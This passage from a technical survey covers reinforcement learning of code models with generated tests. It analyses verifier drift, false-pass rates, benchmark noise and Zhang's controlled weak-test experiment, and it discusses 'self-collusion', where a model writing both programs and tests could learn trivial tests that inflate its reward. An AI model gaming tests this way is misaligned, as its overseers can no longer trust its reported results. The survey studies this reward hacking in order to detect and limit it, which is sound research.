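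The effect is real but moderate. If 80 percent of the tests were correct in both runs, μ would be about 0.43 with the simpler reward and 0.49 with the full one, so counting would work well in either case. The figures also cover only the end of training, so they show that one reward produced a more permissive tester than the other, but not that either tester grew more permissive during training.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate models. The coder earns more for passing tests, and the tester earns more for valid tests that the coder fails. When Wang, Yan and colleagues rewarded the tester for validity alone, it settled on trivial tests during training. The coder's reward rose above the level it reached with balanced rewards, but the coder learned less.

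This drift happened even though the tests' expected outputs were correct. Code-A1 runs each generated test against a reference solution, replaces wrong expected outputs with the solution's own, and discards tests it can't repair.

An easy test and a useful one can differ only slightly, as an example in Code-A1 shows. The task is to find all distinct triplets in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program could return the same triplet twice when the list contained repeated numbers. Before training, the tester generated `[0, 0, 0, 0]` with a target of 0, and the program passed because it ran out of numbers before it could repeat the triplet. After training, the tester generated `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]`, where the two extra ones expose the bug.

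In CURE's main training, a tester that became too permissive would do little direct harm to the coder, because the coder's reward is the number of ground-truth tests its program passes. The generated tests affect only the tester's reward. Wang and colleagues describe CURE as working without ground-truth code, meaning it needs no reference solutions, but it still needs trusted tests. Bad generated tests would mainly cause problems later, when the model uses them to pick the best of several programs. They could also affect the coder indirectly, since both roles share weights.

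In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a coder, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a reward based on generated tests instead of ground-truth tests. The tests came from a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained with CURE. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from ground-truth tests, which is encouraging for rewards made of generated tests.

The tester, however, had already learned from ground-truth tests, so the whole process still relied on labels. It also came from a different base model than the coder, which may have reduced the mistakes they shared. The experiment compares accuracy after training, so it doesn't show whether the reward accepted a larger share of wrong programs at the end than at the start.

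### Mistakes that the coder and tester share

Silva and Perera describe how wrong tests and wrong programs can reinforce each other. A wrong test lowers the ratings of correct programs relative to programs that share its error. Once the wrong programs are rated highly, the test looks more credible because they pass it. Over several rounds, this can pull the whole set of programs away from the problem's description. They saw this drift in an early version of their method, which kept the highest-rated programs and tests.

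Wrong tests can do damage even without this loop. AgentCoder, an earlier system, repairs programs until they pass generated tests, which it treats as correct. In Silva and Perera's comparison on 80 recent contest problems, the open model GPT-OSS-120b solved 52.1 percent with AgentCoder and 57.5 percent when it wrote one program per problem. Silva and Perera attribute the loss to correct programs that AgentCoder changed to satisfy wrong tests. The gap is only about four problems, averaged over three runs, so it is weak evidence by itself.

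BACE tries to break the loop by giving each program and each generated test a probability of being correct, which starts at 20 percent. A test result changes a program's probability more when the test is more likely to be correct. Leaving aside a factor that slows the updates, passing a test that BACE considers 90 percent likely to be correct raises a program's probability from 20 to about 53 percent, and failing it lowers the probability to about 3 percent. If the test's own probability is only 20 percent, passing raises the program's probability to about 23 percent and failing lowers it to 19 percent.

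This weighting would not be enough if wrong programs and wrong tests had made each other credible. BACE therefore also uses the one to three examples in the problem's description as "anchors", which it treats as certainly correct and never changes. A program that fails any anchor gets a probability of zero. In each round, BACE checks programs against the anchors, then uses the surviving programs to judge the generated tests, and only then lets those tests affect the programs.

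Anchors should work well against misreadings that the examples contradict. If the description of the duplicate-removal task included `[1, 2, 2, 3]` and its answer, every program that kept a copy of the 2 would fail. Anchors work less well against mistakes on unusual inputs, which a few simple examples rarely cover. For instance, the program that rounds down would pass an anchor with the list `[2, 4]`.

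BACE's results are consistent with this reasoning but don't prove it. On 37 hard problems, BACE solved 41.4 percent with anchors alone, 44.1 percent with a fixed set of generated tests added, and 49.6 percent when the tests evolved too. The standard deviations across three runs were between 4 and 8 points, so the gain from each step is uncertain. Every version used anchors, so the comparison can't show how much drift they prevented. Silva and Perera leave a version without anchors to future work.

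Revising the tests can also make a shared mistake harder to find. CoSPlay replaces tests that no program passes, because they are likely to be wrong and can't help rank the programs. But Hu and colleagues note that such a test may be correct and expose a bug that all the programs share. A method that relies on agreement can't easily tell these cases apart, and it loses its evidence of the bug if it removes a correct test.

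Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that if one model writes both the program and the tests, and can see its program while writing the tests, it would learn to write trivial tests that the program passes. They call this self-collusion, and reason that the model's reward as coder could make up for any penalty it receives as tester. The argument is plausible, but they support it with earlier work on reward tampering and don't measure collusion in their own experiments.

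In their self-play baseline, where one model writes both programs and tests, they prevent this by input isolation. The tester sees only the problem's description, and every program for that problem faces the same tests. CURE's tester also works from the description alone. Input isolation removes an incentive for the two roles to cooperate, because the tester can't fit a test to a particular program's flaws. But the roles' errors still aren't independent, since both run on the same weights and can misread the description in the same way.

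Hiding the coder's program from the tester also makes the tests less targeted. When Wang, Yan and colleagues did this in Code-A1, the smallest coder's score on HumanEval+ fell from 72.7 to 68.7 percent. Code-A1's tester can read the program without an incentive to write easy tests, because the coder and tester are separate models with opposing rewards. But both start from the same checkpoint, so they may at first misread problems in the same way. Checking the tests against a reference solution catches the resulting errors. A method without reference solutions would lack that protection, even with two models.

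### Selection rules that stop fitting

ZeroCoder, the method from Fan and colleagues, is more exposed to drift than CURE because generated tests help decide the rewards of both roles. For each problem, one model writes eight programs and eight sets of tests. A fixed rule, the selector, then uses the table of passes and failures to pick the programs that are probably correct. In its role as coder, the model receives a reward of 1 for each selected program and 0 for the others.

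Fan and colleagues tried three kinds of selector:

- MaxPass picks the programs that pass the most tests. It works well when the tests are reliable.
- CodeT picks a group of programs with the same pattern of passes and failures. It depends on the correct programs forming a strong enough group.
- B⁴ considers different guesses about which programs and tests are correct, and scores how well each guess explains the table. It has two preset values, one for how rarely wrong programs pass wrong tests and one for how strongly to favour large groups.

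The first preset value in B⁴ is an assumption about $p_{00}$ from CURE's analysis. If the coder and tester start to share more mistakes, $p_{00}$ rises and the preset value no longer fits.

The tester's reward also depends on the selector. ZeroCoder draws one of the selected programs at random and gives a test 1 point if that program passes it. It then adds a mutation score, the share of the program's mutants that fail the test, with a weight that rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during training. A test that can't run loses a point.

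If the selected program is wrong, the agreement point rewards the tester for sharing the program's mistake. Suppose the selector chooses the program that rounds down. A test asserting that the mean of `[1, 2]` is 1 then earns the agreement point, while the correct test, asserting 1.5, does not. Silva and Perera describe the same loop, but here it changes the model's weights.

The mutation score is meant to discourage trivial tests, and it seems to matter a great deal, since the 7-billion-parameter model lost most of its gain in code generation without it. But as the formula stands, a test with an absurd expected output also gets a full mutation score, because every mutant fails it. The reward for such a test equals that for a trivial correct test at the start of training and is 50% higher at the end. A test that the selected program passes and most of its mutants fail still gets a higher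 reward than either.

Before training, ZeroCoder also drops problems whose tables vary too little, such as those where every program passes every test. This left between 990 and 1,396 of the 5,000 problems, depending on the model. The filter uses only the untrained model's tables, so it can't respond to changes during training.

Fan and colleagues then picked 300 training problems at random and ran the official tests on the programs the selectors chose at successive checkpoints during training. The share that failed, called selection noise, fluctuated for the fixed selectors and sometimes rose, which is a sign of selector drift.

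This is close to a direct measurement of verifier drift, although it depends on how thorough the official tests are. When the coder is improving, the false-pass rate can rise a lot even if the noise stays flat, so a rise in noise is more worrying than it may look. Suppose a selector accepts every correct program and 20 percent of the wrong ones. If 30 percent of the programs are correct, 32 percent of its selections are wrong. If the coder improves until half of its programs are correct, only 17 percent of the selections should be wrong. If the noise stays at 32 percent, the selector must be accepting 47 percent of the wrong programs, up from 20 percent.

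ZeroCoder raised the average code scores of all three models with every fixed selector, despite drift in the selector. Fan and colleagues also tried two simpler baselines, which trained only the coder and rewarded it for passing all the generated tests. The model wrote these tests either once before training or afresh at each step. With both baselines, each model's average code score fell below its untrained score, though in one case by only 0.1 points.

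Fan and colleagues suggest that weak tests accepted too many plausible but wrong programs as the coder improved. False rejections may also have contributed. If each of eight tests is correct with probability 0.8 and their errors are independent, a correct program passes all eight only 17 percent of the time. A rule that requires every test to pass can therefore deny most correct programs a reward even when most tests are right.

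To correct the drift, Fan and colleagues recalibrate B⁴ before each training step, using ten problems that have reference solutions and trusted tests. The current model writes programs and tests for these problems. The method then tries 80 combinations of the two preset values and computes the step's rewards with the combination whose chosen programs most often pass the trusted tests. The recalibration takes about 2 percent of the training time.

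Ten problems are few for choosing among 80 combinations, since each combination can only score a whole number from zero to ten and many will tie. But sets of 50 and 100 problems gave similar results, so the choice may not need to be precise. The recalibrated selector also had less noise than the fixed ones throughout training.

The recalibrated selector's advantage could have come partly from just having labels, so Fan and colleagues also gave the fixed selectors the same ten problems as ordinary training examples with trusted rewards. The recalibrated selector still produced the highest average code score for each of the three models. The labels helped more when they were also used to adjust the rule, which supports the view that the fixed rules had stopped fitting.

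Recalibration changes only how the selector uses the table. If all eight programs for a problem are based on the same misreading of it, any selection is wrong, whatever the preset values. The ten labelled problems guide the selector well only if the model's mistakes on them resemble its mistakes on the rest of the training set.

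## What a sparsely tested benchmark can show about drift

Fan and colleagues could see their selectors drift because their training problems came with official tests. People reading about a trained model usually see only its scores on benchmarks such as MBPP. These scores include both correct programs and false passes, so a change in one can hide a change in the other.

### The two parts of a score

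Let c be the share of a model's programs that are correct, and f the benchmark's false-pass rate. If the tests never reject a correct program, the score s is

$$s = c + (1-c)f$$

Suppose 60 percent of a model's programs are correct early in training, and the benchmark's tests accept 30 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 programs, 60 pass because they are correct and 12 of the other 40 pass anyway, so the score is 72. Later, only 58 percent are correct, but the tests accept 40 percent of the wrong ones. The score is now 58 + 0.4 × 42, or 74.8, which is 2.8 points higher even though the model has got slightly worse.

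Subtracting the earlier score from the later one and rearranging gives

$$s_1 - s_0 = (1-f_0)(c_1-c_0) + (1-c_1)(f_1-f_0)$$

In the example, the loss of correct programs lowers the score by 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 points, and the higher false-pass rate raises it by 0.42 × 10, or 4.2 points. A rise in f from 30 to just over 33 percent would have been enough to hide the loss.

Because of the factor (1 − f₀), weak tests also make real changes in correctness look smaller. If a benchmark accepts half of all wrong programs and f stays constant, a 2-point loss in correct programs lowers the score by only 1 point.

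Calculating c from the score s requires knowing f, since c = (s − f)/(1 − f). With a score of 74.8 percent, 72 percent of the programs are correct if f is 10 percent, but only about 50 percent are correct if f is 50 percent. The tests may also reject correct programs. If they accept only a share t of them, the score becomes tc + f(1 − c), so a faulty test can lower a model's score even when its programs are correct.

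The reward has its own false-pass rate, which doesn't appear in the formula. Verifier drift can affect a benchmark score only by changing which programs the coder writes.

### The false-pass rate depends on the model

The value of f seems to depend on the model being tested, so researchers can't measure it once for a benchmark and use it to correct every score. Liu and colleagues don't report f, but we can estimate it roughly from their HumanEval results by taking the programs that failed the base or extra tests and calculating what share of them had passed the base tests. That share is 51 percent for GPT-4 (12.2 out of 23.8 percentage points), 27 percent for ChatGPT (9.8 out of 36.6), and 8 percent for CodeGen-16B, an older open model (6.1 out of 73.2). The table gives the same calculation in numbers of programs, with one program for each of the 164 problems.

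| Model | Wrong programs, by all tests | Of these, passed base tests | Implied false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39 | 20 | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 60 | 16 | 27% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 58 | 14 | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 54 | 7 | 13% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 94 | 15 | 16% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 104 | 10 | 10% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 108 | 6 | 6% |
| CodeGen-16B | 120 | 10 | 8% |

These rates are estimates. The calculation treats every program that passes HumanEval+ as correct, so any wrong program that passes makes the true rate higher than the one in the table. Some programs that failed the extra tests may have been correct but too slow, which would make the true rate lower. The counts are also small. GPT-4 had 20 false passes out of 39 wrong programs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 36 to 67 percent.

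The rate tends to be higher for stronger models, probably because weak models write many programs that fail on almost any input. A strong model handles ordinary cases correctly, and its remaining mistakes are on unusual inputs that a handful of tests will often miss.

The three CodeLlama models give the clearest comparison because they differ mainly in size. The gap between the base score and the full score grows with model size, from 3.7 to 6.1 to 9.1 points. With 200 sampled programs per problem, the false-pass rate also rises, from 7 to 12 to 16 percent, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few chance results.

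The gap between pass rates on the base and extra tests is hard to use as a sign of drift. Training with a good reward makes a model stronger, and a stronger model can have a wider gap without any drift. The gap equals (1 − c)f, where 1 − c is the share of programs that are wrong and f is the share of those that pass the base tests. As the wrong programs run out, the gap must eventually narrow, even if f keeps rising.

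### Comparing with a control run

Separating drift from ordinary improvement requires a control run, which is a second training run with the same starting model, problems and settings, but with a reward from trusted tests. The comparison should use points where both runs pass the same share of problems on the full suite, since f depends on the model's strength.

Suppose both runs reach 70 percent on MBPP+, but the model trained on generated tests scores 80 percent on the base tests and the control scores 76. The implied false-pass rates are 10/30, or 33 percent, for the model trained on generated tests and 6/30, or 20 percent, for the control. The two models are about equally strong, so greater strength can't explain the difference. The model trained on generated tests has apparently learned to make mistakes that the base tests are worse at catching.

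A single control run may not be enough. Phind-CodeLlama and ChatGPT have similar base scores, but their implied rates are 13 and 27 percent. Part of that difference is noise, since the rates from sampled programs are 14 and 18 percent. Still, two models' rates can differ this much for reasons unrelated to a drifting reward, so several control runs would be needed to find out how much the rate normally varies.

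### When the benchmark has the same blind spots

If the generated tests and the benchmark's tests both use only lists with whole-number means, the earlier program that rounds down the mean of a list earns its reward and also passes the benchmark.

Whether the benchmark shares the reward's blind spot can make a large difference to the score. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 programs are correct, and 12 of the 40 wrong ones pass. Suppose training replaces ten of the correct programs with programs that round down. If the benchmark has the same blind spot as the reward, all ten still pass, so the score stays at 72 and f rises from 30 to 44 percent. If it doesn't, all ten fail, so the score drops to 62 and f falls to 24 percent, because the benchmark catches all the new mistakes. A benchmark's false-pass rate can therefore fall even while the reward is drifting badly.

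In the triplet problem from Wang, Yan and colleagues' Code-A1 experiments, the coder's faulty program passes all eight of the original tests and all eight tests that the tester wrote before it was trained. Four of the tester's tests are identical to original tests, including the expected output. The other four don't repeat numbers in the way that makes the program return the same triplet twice. A benchmark using the original tests and a reward based on the untrained tester would therefore both have accepted the faulty program.

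This single problem was picked to illustrate how the tester improved, so it doesn't show how often such overlap happens. We might still expect overlap, because people and language models both tend to test the empty list, a list of zeros and the example from the problem's description, and language models learned to write tests from human-written ones.

Overlap should be less common when the tester gets the expected output wrong. In the duplicate-removal task, a tester that misreads the problem rewards programs that keep one copy of each repeated number. Almost any correct test with a repeated number would catch those programs, so even a benchmark with three tests per problem has a fair chance of revealing the damage. Such a benchmark is much less likely to reveal a mistake that only appears on inputs nobody thought to test.

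Some training methods rule out wrong expected outputs, which leaves only the harder problem of tests that miss the inputs on which a program fails. Code-A1 does this by checking each generated test against a reference solution. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar method called UTRL, which also trains a separate coder and tester and discards every generated test that the reference solution fails. The coder's reward is the share of the remaining tests that its program passes. The tester's reward rises with the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one valid test, which should push it towards inputs that earlier tests neglected. Still, if the tester never finds an input that exposes a wrong program, that program gets full reward. A sparsely tested benchmark is poorly suited to detecting this.

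### How much of a change is noise

With one program per problem, the standard error of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of problems. At a score of 72 percent, it is 3.5 points on HumanEval's 164 problems and 2.3 points on the 378 problems of the current MBPP+. The 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 7 points either way for HumanEval and 4.5 for MBPP+. A rise of 2.8 points, as in the first example, is well within both.

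Comparing two checkpoints on the same problems is more precise, because most problems have the same result both times. The strength of the evidence depends on how many problems change. Suppose a later checkpoint solves 12 HumanEval problems that the earlier one failed, and fails 8 that the earlier one solved. The score rises by 2.4 points, but 20 coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. On 378 problems, a similar rate of change might give 28 gains and 17 losses, for a rise of 2.9 points. A split at least that uneven would occur in 45 coin tosses about one time in seven.

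Changes in f are even harder to detect, because f is measured only on the wrong programs. In the first example, f rose from 30 to 40 percent. On HumanEval, that would be about 20 false passes among 66 wrong programs, then 28 among 69. If we treat the two sets of programs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so a real rise of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. With 378 problems, the standard error is about 5 points. Both estimates assume that a better suite has already sorted the programs into correct and wrong.

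Researchers can reduce the noise by sampling more programs per problem. Wang, Yan and colleagues average over 32 programs. Wang and colleagues, who developed CURE, average over 16 evaluation runs and report a standard error of 0.25 points for their 14-billion-parameter model's gain on MBPP. This standard error only covers variation between repeated tests of the same trained model. Repeating the training with a different random seed might have changed the gain by more than 0.25 points.

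High scores also make drift harder to detect, because the term for the false-pass rate is multiplied by (1 − c₁), which shrinks as the model approaches full marks. If 95 percent of the programs are correct, a rise in f from 30 to 60 percent adds only 1.5 points to the score, or between two and three HumanEval problems. CURE's smallest model already scored 88.4 percent on MBPP before training, and 89.5 percent afterwards.

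What the coder learned from a bad reward may also have little effect on easy problems. A model that can compute a mean correctly will probably keep doing so, even if it has learned to guess on contest problems that are too hard for it. An easy benchmark would then miss the damage because it doesn't include such problems.

### What four papers measured

CURE, ZeroCoder, Code-A1 and UTRL all train a coder and a tester together, but their authors checked the results in quite different ways.

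| Method and source | Benchmarks for the coder | Tests used for HumanEval or MBPP | Control with trusted rewards | How generated tests were judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, Wang and colleagues | MBPP, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, CodeForces | MBPP base tests | Only in a side experiment | Agreement with a reference program, which on some benchmarks another model wrote |
| ZeroCoder, Fan and colleagues | MBPP, LiveCodeBench, APPS, CodeForces | Apparently MBPP base tests | Yes, but only average scores | Agreement with a reference program, and share of mutants caught |
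| Code-A1, Wang, Yan and colleagues | HumanEval+, MBPP+, BigCodeBench | Extra tests included | Yes, on every benchmark | Accuracy and share of mutants caught on a separate test-writing benchmark |
| UTRL, Lee and colleagues | 945 contest problems from TACO | Neither benchmark | Yes | Picking good programs, and agreement with the scores that human-written tests give |

Fan and colleagues call their benchmark MBPP, but every MBPP score they report corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 378, the size of EvalPlus's current set. They appear to have used only the base tests, because they give Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct 83.6 percent before training, while Wang, Yan and colleagues give the same model 72.0 percent on MBPP+.

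ZeroCoder is the only one of the four that can compute the coder's reward without any reference solution or trusted test, so it is the most exposed to drift. Yet its MBPP evaluation seems to have used only the base tests. The extra tests were used for Code-A1, which had already used a reference solution to remove the wrong expected outputs. None of the papers gives both base and extra scores for the same model before and after training, so the change in f can't be calculated.

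A generated test usually counts as accurate if it agrees with a program known or believed to be correct. CURE and ZeroCoder use MBPP's own reference solutions. Where a benchmark has none, they use a program from a larger model that passes all the official tests. CURE used the best of up to three attempts by QwQ-32B, and ZeroCoder used one of eight attempts by Qwen3-235B-A22B. If the official tests missed a mistake in that program, a generated test with the same mistake would count as accurate, and a correct test that exposed the mistake would count as wrong.

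Accurate tests can also miss most faults. Before Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, 99.4 percent of its tests for LiveCodeBench problems agreed with the reference program, but an average test caught only 9.3 percent of the mutants.

The next table shows some of the reported scores, in percent. The control column is for models trained with trusted rewards.

| Method and model | Benchmark | Before training | After training | Control |
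|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, 14B | MBPP | 76.3 | 78.5 | – |
| CURE, 14B | CodeForces | 7.3 | 12.1 | – |
| ZeroCoder without labels, 7B | MBPP | 83.6 | 83.6 to 85.4 | – |
| ZeroCoder without labels, 7B | Average of six scores | 34.7 | 35.1 to 39.8 | 43.2 |
| ZeroCoder with ten labelled problems, 7B | Average of six scores | 34.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Code-A1, 1.5B | HumanEval+ | 63.4 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Code-A1, 7B | HumanEval+ | 83.7 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
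| Code-A1, 7B | MBPP+ | 72.0 | 74.5 | 74.2 |

Code-A1 has the most useful controls. Its coders do about as well as coders trained on the dataset's original tests, or slightly better, and this holds on benchmarks with extra tests. Some of the differences are tiny, however, such as the 0.3-point lead on MBPP+, which is about one problem out of 378.

A language model may also have written some of the "human" tests used as the control. Wang, Yan and colleagues describe these tests as human-annotated, but the problems come from KodCode, and the title of the KodCode paper calls it a synthetic dataset. The result still suggests that Code-A1's generated tests are no worse for training than the tests that came with the problems. It provides little evidence about a reward without reference solutions.

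Lee and colleagues likewise report that their coder performs about as well as one trained on human-written tests. The same limit applies, because their method, UTRL, also filters its tests with reference solutions.

ZeroCoder's control bears more directly on drift. With ten labelled problems for recalibration, its 7-billion-parameter model nearly matches the control, and without labels its best selector is 3.4 points behind. But these scores are averages that give equal weight to MBPP, which has 378 problems, and the competition-level part of APPS, which has 60. One competition problem therefore moves the average about as much as six MBPP problems. ZeroCoder reports only the average for the control, so readers can't tell whether MBPP would have shown the difference.

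Wang, Yan and colleagues ran CURE's trained models on the extra tests but didn't run the models from before CURE's training, so their figures can't show what that training changed. The 14-billion-parameter model scores 72.9 percent on MBPP+, compared with 78.5 on MBPP in the original paper, but the 5.6-point difference isn't a count of false passes because the problems and the format also differ. Wang and colleagues used MBPP's standard test set and converted its asserts to plain text input and output. For CURE's smallest model, the two papers' scores are 89.5 and 66.1. Extra tests alone are unlikely to account for that 23-point gap, and differences in prompts or in the permitted length of answers probably explain much of it.

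### MBPP and CodeForces after CURE's training

CURE's 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points on MBPP, a relative increase of 3 percent, and 4.8 points on CodeForces, a relative increase of two thirds. CodeForces is a collection of much harder contest problems, so the difference between these gains doesn't establish that MBPP's weak tests hid most of the improvement.

The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. MBPP had less room for improvement, and CURE trained on contest problems, which resemble CodeForces problems far more than they do MBPP's short exercises. The contrast also reverses when measured by the share of the model's failures that training removed, which was about 9 percent on MBPP and 5 percent on CodeForces. For CURE's 7-billion-parameter model, even the gain in points was larger on MBPP (3.9) than on CodeForces (2.8).

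These gains also aren't evidence about rewards based on generated tests, since CURE's coder was rewarded with ground-truth tests. The contrast does show that the same training can look minor on one benchmark and substantial on another. The MBPP score alone also doesn't show how much of the 2.2-point gain came from more programs being correct and how much from the tests accepting more of the wrong ones. If MBPP's tests accepted 30 percent of wrong programs both before and after training, the share of correct programs rose by about 3 points. If the share of correct programs didn't change, a rise in f from 30 to about 36.5 percent would have produced the same score.

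### MBPP scores after training with poor rewards

Fan and colleagues' two simpler baselines offer a more direct check, because their rewards came from generated tests and lowered every model's average code score. Each baseline was applied to three models, and the MBPP score fell in all six training runs, by 3 to 16 problems out of 378. The runs aren't independent, because they share the same problems, but the consistent drop suggests that even MBPP's base tests can show when a reward has gone wrong.

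The size of the drop on MBPP is a poor guide to how much a model declines on other benchmarks, though. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained on a fixed set of generated tests, it lost only 3 problems on MBPP, but on APPS it lost 5 of the 60 introductory problems and 8 of the 60 competition problems. With the same kind of reward, Qwen3-4B lost 16 problems on MBPP, while its scores on LiveCodeBench and CodeForces rose slightly.

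A small fall in MBPP score isn't a reliable sign of drift either. With two of ZeroCoder's selectors, Qwen3-4B solved 4 or 5 fewer MBPP problems while its average code score rose by about 3 points. Anyone with access to the trained models could learn more by running EvalPlus's extra tests, which already cover what appear to be the same 378 problems, on the models' MBPP programs. Comparing the false-pass rates before and after training, and with the control's, would show whether more wrong programs are passing MBPP's tests while the scores stay stable.

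## What happens when a model is trained on weak tests

A control run is needed to show whether weak tests in training caused a model's mistakes, because running EvalPlus's extra tests on the trained model can't show this by itself. In July 2026, Zhang published an experiment that included a control run, using MBPP's original tests as one reward and EvalPlus's extra tests as the other.

### One set of problems, two rewards

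Zhang used 250 of the 378 MBPP problems for training and held out the other 128, along with HumanEval's 164 problems, for evaluation. The two runs in each pair used the same model, random seed and amount of computation, and each lasted 400 steps. The weak-test run rewarded programs that passed the original tests (about 3 per problem), and the strong-test run rewarded programs that passed the extra tests (about 105 per problem). Zhang then scored both models on the held-out problems using only the extra tests.

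The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five seeds for each reward. Zhang repeated the whole experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Zhang preregistered the experiment by writing down the questions, measurements and criteria before collecting the data. This makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The paper labels the planned analyses "confirmatory" and the ones Zhang chose after seeing the data "exploratory".

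A program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones is only an apparent false pass. It may be correct, because the extra tests contain errors too.

### Higher rewards without a clear loss of ability

The main model earned 8.37 points more reward under the weak tests. Zhang's figures imply that about 58.8 percent of its programs earned reward under the weak tests and about 50.4 percent under the strong tests. Apparent false passes made up about 8.8 percent of all programs in the weak-test runs, or 15 percent of the rewarded ones. These false passes account for the whole difference in reward.

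In the main confirmatory result, the models trained on strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher on the held-out problems than those trained on weak tests. Zhang had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of less than 1.5 points from training on weak tests, and the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the loss was 0.75. The bound was also below 1.5 for the other two model families, although for Llama it exceeded 1.5 on the held-out MBPP problems alone.

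The margin of 0.75 points was generous considering how little the models learned. With either reward, the main model gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems and about 1.6 on HumanEval, or roughly 2 points overall. A loss as large as the margin would be about a third of that gain. The experiment rules out large damage from the weak tests, but they may still have reduced the gain from training by a fair amount.

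A good held-out score is weak evidence that the reward was accurate. One in seven rewarded programs was an apparent false pass, yet even a held-out evaluation with more than a hundred tests per problem showed no clear effect.

### Predicting where a weak suite fails

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and ran both sets of tests on them. If ten programs passed the original tests and four of those failed the extra ones, the problem's "leakiness" was 40 percent.

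This audit predicted quite well which problems would produce apparent false passes during training. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the problems identically, and 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On the 77 training problems with some measured leakiness, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs were apparent false passes, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173.

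| Result | Qwen, 1.5B | DeepSeek, 1.3B | Llama, 1B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Confirmatory |
| Difference in apparent false passes, leaky against other problems (points) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 | Confirmatory |
| Apparent false passes that were truly wrong | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% | Exploratory |
| Advantage of strong tests on leaky held-out problems (points) | 1.60 | −1.39 | Positive but uncertain | Exploratory |

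The last row comes closest to showing local damage. The Qwen models trained on weak tests did worse on held-out problems with leaky suites, but the DeepSeek models did better. Five problems accounted for 60 percent of the Qwen difference. It would be risky to conclude anything from these results.

The audit takes few resources, but it requires a stronger test suite for comparison. Anyone who has one for every problem could train on it instead, unless it is too slow to run at each training step. Generated-test rewards are usually meant for problems without such a suite, so the audit would be possible only on a labelled sample.

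### Errors in MBPP+

Zhang first tried checking samples of apparent false passes by hand. In the first sample, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on faults in the tests. In the second, Zhang had classed 20 programs as wrong, and further evidence overturned 6 of those verdicts. Zhang then went through all 2,821 apparent false passes from the main model's training, using written rules for each kind of case.

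Under the final rules, 47.57 percent of them were truly wrong (95 percent confidence interval: 36.4 to 60.5 percent), so genuine false passes received about 7 percent of all rewards in the weak-test runs. The share judged truly wrong had been 68.84 percent under the first rules and 59.91 percent under a later set, and it fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. Zhang made the final ruling on every problem, so someone else might have arrived at a somewhat different share.

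Several of the faults come from MBPP+'s reference solutions, which supply the expected outputs:

- Problem 806 asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites the longest run so far with the latest one, so it returns 0 for `Aaa` instead of 1. As a result, 48 of the 102 extra tests demand wrong answers.
- Problem 639 says to remove names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also removes names with a capital later on, such as "McKay", and a program that follows the description fails 38 of 111 tests.
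- Problem 267 requires a whole number as input, but three tests use decimal numbers such as `1e7`. All 97 of its apparent false passes were due to the tests.
- Problem 771 asks whether an expression has balanced brackets. One test uses an empty string, which the description doesn't cover, and this test alone failed 60 of the problem's 81 apparent false passes.

Problem 781 is different, because its large inputs cause correct but slow programs to run out of time.

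A few problems like these account for much of the misclassification. For each problem, Zhang calculated the share of rejected programs that were truly wrong, and these shares averaged 81 percent. So on most leaky problems, the programs that the extra tests rejected were usually wrong.

Because of these faults, the false-pass rates estimated earlier from base and extra scores are less certain, at least for MBPP. A model that handles problem 806 correctly can look as if it is exploiting weak tests. The strong-test runs also trained on a reward that rejected some correct programs, so Zhang compared two imperfect rewards. The held-out problems may have similar faults, but these should affect both models' scores about equally.

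### "Selection, not learning"

Weak tests can push a model towards wrong programs. In 11.9 percent of the main model's groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program was an apparent false pass. In those groups, the training algorithm made only those programs more probable. However, the share of rewards that went to apparent false passes rose only slightly, from 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 percent in the last.

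Zhang argues that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and didn't teach them new ones. To check this, Zhang sampled new programs from the three untrained models on 11 problems that had kept producing apparent false passes. On 9 of the 11, the untrained models' apparent false passes gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. When Zhang pooled the programs from all three families, this held on 7 of the 11.

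Five of the 11 problems in this exploratory check are the ones with faulty or demanding extra tests described above, which weakens the evidence. The "wrong" output on those problems was often correct, so it's unsurprising that untrained models produced it. The result still held for five of the other six problems. The check shows that most of these mistakes existed before training, and the steady share of apparent false passes suggests that training didn't make them much more common relative to correct programs.

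Zhang also found no sign of deliberate-looking tricks, such as programs that hard-code the tests' answers. The wrong programs read like honest attempts.

Zhang preregistered 800-step runs with the DeepSeek and Llama models, using three seeds for each reward, to test whether 400 steps had been too few. The share of groups in which every rewarded program was an apparent false pass didn't rise in either family. The DeepSeek runs could reliably have detected a rise of about 3.4 points over the whole run. The Llama runs would have missed a 4-point rise about 63 percent of the time.

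As with ZeroCoder's selectors, though, the false-pass rate can rise as the coder improves, even if false passes remain a constant share of rewarded programs. The DeepSeek model's share of correct programs rose by about 6 points over the 800 steps. If apparent false passes stay at 15 percent of rewarded programs while correct programs rise from 34 to 40 percent of the total, the share of wrong programs that the suite accepts would rise from 9 to 12 percent, a small drift.

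### What the experiment leaves open

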